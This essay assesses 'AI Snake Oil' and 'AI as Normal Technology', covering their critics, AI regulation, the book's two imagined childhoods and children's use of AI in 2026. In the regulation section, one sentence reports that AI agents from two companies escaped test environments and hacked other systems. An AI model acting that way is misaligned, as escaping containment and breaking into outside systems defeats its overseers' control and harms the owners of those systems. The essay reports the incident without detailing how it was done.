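In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will transform society gradually and under human control, as electricity did. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, asks what changed between *AI Snake Oil* and that title. In Watters (2026), *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the text of a talk she gave on 23 November, she denies that AI has started to work as advertised and suggests that people may have got used to the fraud. She also argues that calling a technology normal makes its progress seem natural and inevitable, and hides the companies, armies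 and governments that chose its direction. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that engineers learn to meet the wishes of those in power because they can't practise their profession otherwise.

Watters admits that her reading may be ungenerous, and her reading of the title change is. The book already applied "snake oil" mainly to predictive AI, and Narayanan said again in August 2026 that the label largely doesn't apply to generative AI. The word "normal" is a response to a different claim, that AI is becoming something like a separate species that people can't control. The essay also leaves room for political choice, since it treats the speed and direction of adoption as subject to institutions and laws.

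Ohm's criticism is narrower and more persuasive. He agrees with much of the essay, but says the book's "storm-the-barricades fervor" recedes in the later work, which centres on milder measures such as funding research on AI risks, building early warning systems and promoting competition. He wanted more about how AI strengthens already powerful people, and less about resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

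A comparison of the two programmes mostly supports him. Like the chapter, the essay rejects the idea of a choice between regulation and innovation, but it uses a better example, a 2000 US law that gave electronic signatures legal force and helped online commerce to spread. The essay also keeps the idea of taxing AI companies to support the arts, and extends it to journalism. It drops partial lotteries and no longer organises its argument around broken institutions. It says little about a new labour movement. It proposes stronger safety nets for people who lose from automation, so workers would receive help, whereas the book had imagined them organising to demand it.

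The largest addition concerns catastrophic risks, which the book had discussed in an earlier chapter. Some people who fear these risks want to restrict who can build or obtain the most powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments couldn't enforce such limits for long, because the cost of building a given model keeps falling. They add that relying on a few tightly controlled models would create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks, whether or not the attackers use AI. Ohm notes that they regard some AI safety laws as premature, including the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They think people will know better what to prepare for if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) ever comes close.

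This argument retains some of the book's concern about power, because limiting advanced AI to a few approved companies would entrench the people now in charge. But resilience mainly protects the public from the effects of AI and does little to change who profits from the technology, which is the root cause Ohm wants to address.

Lawmakers have since moved towards stronger powers over the most advanced models, though the book finds most snake oil elsewhere. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and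 OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress, none of them law, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which is close to the licensing the authors oppose. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. That would keep regulators better informed, though evaluators who work with a company's staff every day might come to share its views. None of these measures mainly addresses hiring departments that buy bad scoring tools, so the chapter's advice on deception law and better-funded enforcement still matters in such cases.

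## Two imagined childhoods and what readers are asked to do

Better regulation depends on governments that want to pass it and voters who ask for it. Narayanan and Kapoor end their chapter by imagining two children, Kai and Maya, one growing up in a society that handles AI badly and the other in one that handles it well. In the table of contents, Kai's story begins on page 281 and Maya's on page 285, so his runs about four pages and hers about six. Both children would have turned four around the end of 2026.

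Few reviewers discuss the stories. Żulicki gives the fullest account, a paragraph describing a bad future and then a good one without naming either child. The bad future is probably Kai's, because his story comes first and the authors' closing appeal to readers appears in the pages about Maya.

### Kai's world and Maya's world

People in Kai's world see AI as powerful and dangerous, so the law forbids children to use it. Children get around the ban. They grow more dependent on AI, and technology companies make more money from them, much as Żulicki says happens with social media today.

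The American children's privacy law suggests how a ban could have this effect. It led platforms to ban under-13s but didn't keep them out. Narayanan had predicted something similar for chatbots in a post on the AI Snake Oil newsletter. One reader agreed in a comment that "the tech majors will pretend no kids use their platforms" and that children would pretend to be older, until a panic followed.

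AI is everywhere in Maya's world, but people know its limits, so it neither excites nor frightens them. Organisations have given up automating various processes and reformed themselves instead. Universities have far more money to study AI and its effects on children. Stricter antitrust, labour and copyright laws have pushed technology companies into new business models. Żulicki doesn't describe either child's parents or teachers, the products the children use, or what becomes of them as adults. Other reviewers add no detail.

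The technology is much the same in both worlds. The worlds differ in whether the law bans children from AI, how companies earn their money, how much independent research there is, and whether institutions reform. The companies' business model probably matters most. Kai's ban does so much damage because the products people can use once it no longer applies make money from dependence. Maya's knowledge of AI's limits wouldn't protect her much from an app designed to keep her using it.

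### What two stories can prove

Readers who mention the stories have mixed opinions of them. On Goodreads, Trina found the two worlds interesting, while Jens Hieber thought one of them was "a bit utopic" and the chapter's suggestions were vague. Żulicki says the stories have no scientific method and little grounding in academic literature, so a reviewer could dismiss them as unsupported claims in semi-literary form. But he agrees with their main point, that the future depends on how society responds to technology, and finds it surprisingly humanistic coming from two computer scientists.

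The stories make it easier to see that the same technology could lead to different childhoods. They can't show which choices would make the difference, because the law, the companies, the universities and public attitudes are all different in Maya's world. A country could keep young children away from chatbots and also break up the companies that make them, or it could do neither, which is roughly what the United States has done so far.

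The stories also don't show that ordinary people can bring about Maya's world, which would require legislators to pass several laws that rich companies oppose. Ali, another Goodreads reviewer, calls the book's recommendations sensible but says they rely on a government that cares about just outcomes, or a population able to hold it to account. The happy ending relies on the same assumption.

Both stories also assume that AI changes slowly enough for society to learn its limits. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor rejected utopian and dystopian accounts of AI and said its effects would unfold over decades. AI as Normal Technology later compared the authors' view with AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In that scenario, AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in 2027, when Kai and Maya would be starting school.

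If AI improves anywhere near that fast, what Maya's parents know about its weaknesses could be out of date before she can read. University studies of children, which take years, would describe products that no longer exist. Narayanan and Kapoor's usual reply is that people and institutions adopt technology much more slowly than laboratories invent it. That is a good reply for hospitals and courts, which have to change their procedures first, but it is less convincing for children, who can start using a chatbot without anybody's approval.

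### The authors' optimism

Narayanan and Kapoor call themselves optimists in the book, and a peer reviewer objected, asking why they were taking a position on the future at all. Kapoor cited community resistance in reply. He also said in their interview with Tech Policy Press that AI's spread through society was at something of a tipping point, when most people had some say in how they used it and what it became, and he pointed to the creative things people had done with models they could run themselves.

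Choosing how to use AI is very different from influencing what it becomes. A parent can decide whether a four-year-old gets a tablet, but has little influence over how the maker of the tablet's apps earns money. Parents do sometimes have more influence. In May 2026, the newsletter writer Amber Ivey reported that parents had stopped a study that would have filmed preschool children for AI training (Ivey, 2026). This is the kind of resistance Kapoor had in mind, though stopping one study is much easier than changing a global company's business model.

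Narayanan's optimism extends to his own family. He told Tech Policy Press that both his children had owned iPads since they were one or two. The family always supervises their use, because he thinks the best protection against addiction is to introduce devices early and teach good habits almost daily. On nature walks, they use AI to identify trees and birds.

By August 2026, when his children were four and seven, Narayanan had made them about 50 learning apps, according to Lichtenberg. One taught phonics and helped his son start reading at three. He has said that having AI write an app for a single lesson, such as one on fractions, is far easier than finding a decent one in an app store. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Narayanan calls 95% of children's learning apps "addictive garbage".

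Sam Altman, whose company makes ChatGPT, plans to be more cautious with his own child. He would "rather be on the late end of what's reasonable" in letting his son talk to AI, according to Axios' *Human attention is childhood's next digital divide* (2026). In Michigan Public's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026), Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and paediatrics at the University of Chicago, worries that AI companions will replace the human contact that young brains evolved to learn from. Axios reports that she also points to research showing that young children are more likely to treat AI as a person and to trust what it tells them.

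Suskind and Narayanan may disagree less than they seem to. Suskind worries about AI that takes the parent's place, but when Narayanan identifies a bird with his daughter or son, the child still has a parent's attention. Narayanan's approach takes a lot of adult time, though, and he accepts that few parents have the skills to build good lessons with AI. The chapter puts Kai and Maya in different societies, but they could live on the same street. One child would have a parent who chooses and supervises the software, and the other would have a talking toy because the parents are at work.

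### Advice to buyers, citizens and engineers

In the chapter, the authors make only a broad appeal to readers, inviting everyone to help shape AI's future. Their *Exercises and discussion prompts* for the chapter ask students whether they plan to change anything in their lives or careers, and what could influence how AI affects their intended profession. Princeton University Press's *Suggestions for Using AI Snake Oil in a College Seminar* asks how people can contribute to a more truthful conversation about AI as users, students and citizens. Neither document mentions Kai or Maya.

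Narayanan and Kapoor give more practical advice in the newsletter post where they announced the book, well before they finished it. They tell buyers to ask sellers critical questions, and say the seller is at fault if they can't give an explanation the buyer understands. They ask citizens to protest when an algorithm makes decisions about them without transparency, and to resist surveillance AI through the democratic process. They ask engineers to "refuse to build AI snake oil".

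This should help buyers who want a product that works, but it won't help much with a hiring department that mainly wants an excuse to shorten its pile of applications. Citizens can protest only if they know an algorithm was involved. An engineer who refuses a project may lose the job to someone who doesn't mind, so refusing would work better if many engineers did it together, as they might in the labour movement the chapter hopes for.

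The authors' advice to students is closer to Maya's upbringing. In one of the *Exercises and discussion prompts*, students spend at least an hour using a chatbot to learn something they already wanted to learn, preferably with some way to check its answers. In another, they discuss the book's questions first and then put some of them to a chatbot to compare the two ways of learning. Students who do this will see for themselves where the software fails, but an hour's exercise can't show them what years of heavy use would do to their abilities.

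### Children and AI in 2026

A Pew Research Center survey cited in the National Education Policy Center's *Secret Agent Man* found that more than half of American teenagers use AI for their homework. They started using it with little or no training from their schools. Younger children encounter AI through toys. A speaker on the Brookings podcast *AI and toddlers* said that children aged four to eight were already spending about four hours a day on screens when large numbers of AI toys went on sale in the United States before the holidays.

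The evidence of harm consists largely of warnings and individual cases. Longreads' *What Will It Take to Get AI Out of Schools* (2026) summarises an article by Jessica Winter, who finds growing resistance to AI in education and cites research on risks to children's cognitive and social development. At a Brookings event (2026), the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein argued that AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners, are a public health crisis and not just another problem of technology oversight. AI for Kids Weekly mentions research in which many teenagers reported uncomfortable or harmful experiences with chatbots. These reports justify concern, but they can't show how often AI causes lasting harm or how those teenagers would have fared without it.

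Boulter criticises the book for not examining how AI discourages critical and unstructured thinking, especially among the young. He doesn't mention Maya's world, where researchers have the money to study AI's effects on children. "AI Snake Oil" evidently treats the question as important, but a story about future research doesn't answer it.

The best-known case of alleged harm involves Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Other families later sued too. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025 and agreed to settle several of the cases in January 2026, so no jury decided whether its product had caused the deaths.

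In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned Character.AI and other AI companies that they would answer for knowingly harming children. That November, Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to teenagers and instead offered them Stories, a feature for making interactive fiction with its characters.

This history supports the authors' concern about products that encourage dependence, but it differs from Kai's story. Teenagers became attached to the chatbots while the company still openly allowed them to use them, and the restrictions came after the lawsuits. Private lawsuits, which are missing from Żulicki's summary of the two worlds, seem to have done more to change the company's treatment of children than any ban.

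Lawmakers have begun to act, mostly in the states. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because he feared it could amount to a ban on minors' use, a concern similar to one raised in the chapter. In June 2026, Ivey reported that Maryland, Connecticut and New York had all acted on children and AI in a single week. A bill in Congress would let schools spend existing federal money on teaching AI literacy, according to AI for Kids Weekly, and that would be a small step towards Maya's world.

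Axios reported that no federal law covered AI toys as of July 2026, though a House bill would ban toys with built-in chatbots, and legislators in New York and California had introduced similar bills. The chapter's argument against bans is weaker for toys, because a toddler can't easily buy a banned toy the way a teenager can lie about his age to a website, and regulators can inspect what shops sell. A toy ban could also leave very young children free to use AI with a parent, as Narayanan's children do.

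Older students have a problem that neither bans nor supervision will solve. Narayanan told Lichtenberg in August 2026 that his undergraduate and graduate students were "in a bind". Employers will expect them to be fluent with AI, but if they rely on it too much, they won't learn to tell whether its answers are right. He said faculty were often "clueless" about what to advise and lacked "bravery". He contrasts a "growth cycle", in which people work with AI and keep their expertise, with a "dependence spiral". University students can at least draw on what they learned before chatbots existed, but children of Kai and Maya's age will have to learn to judge AI's answers with AI already at hand.
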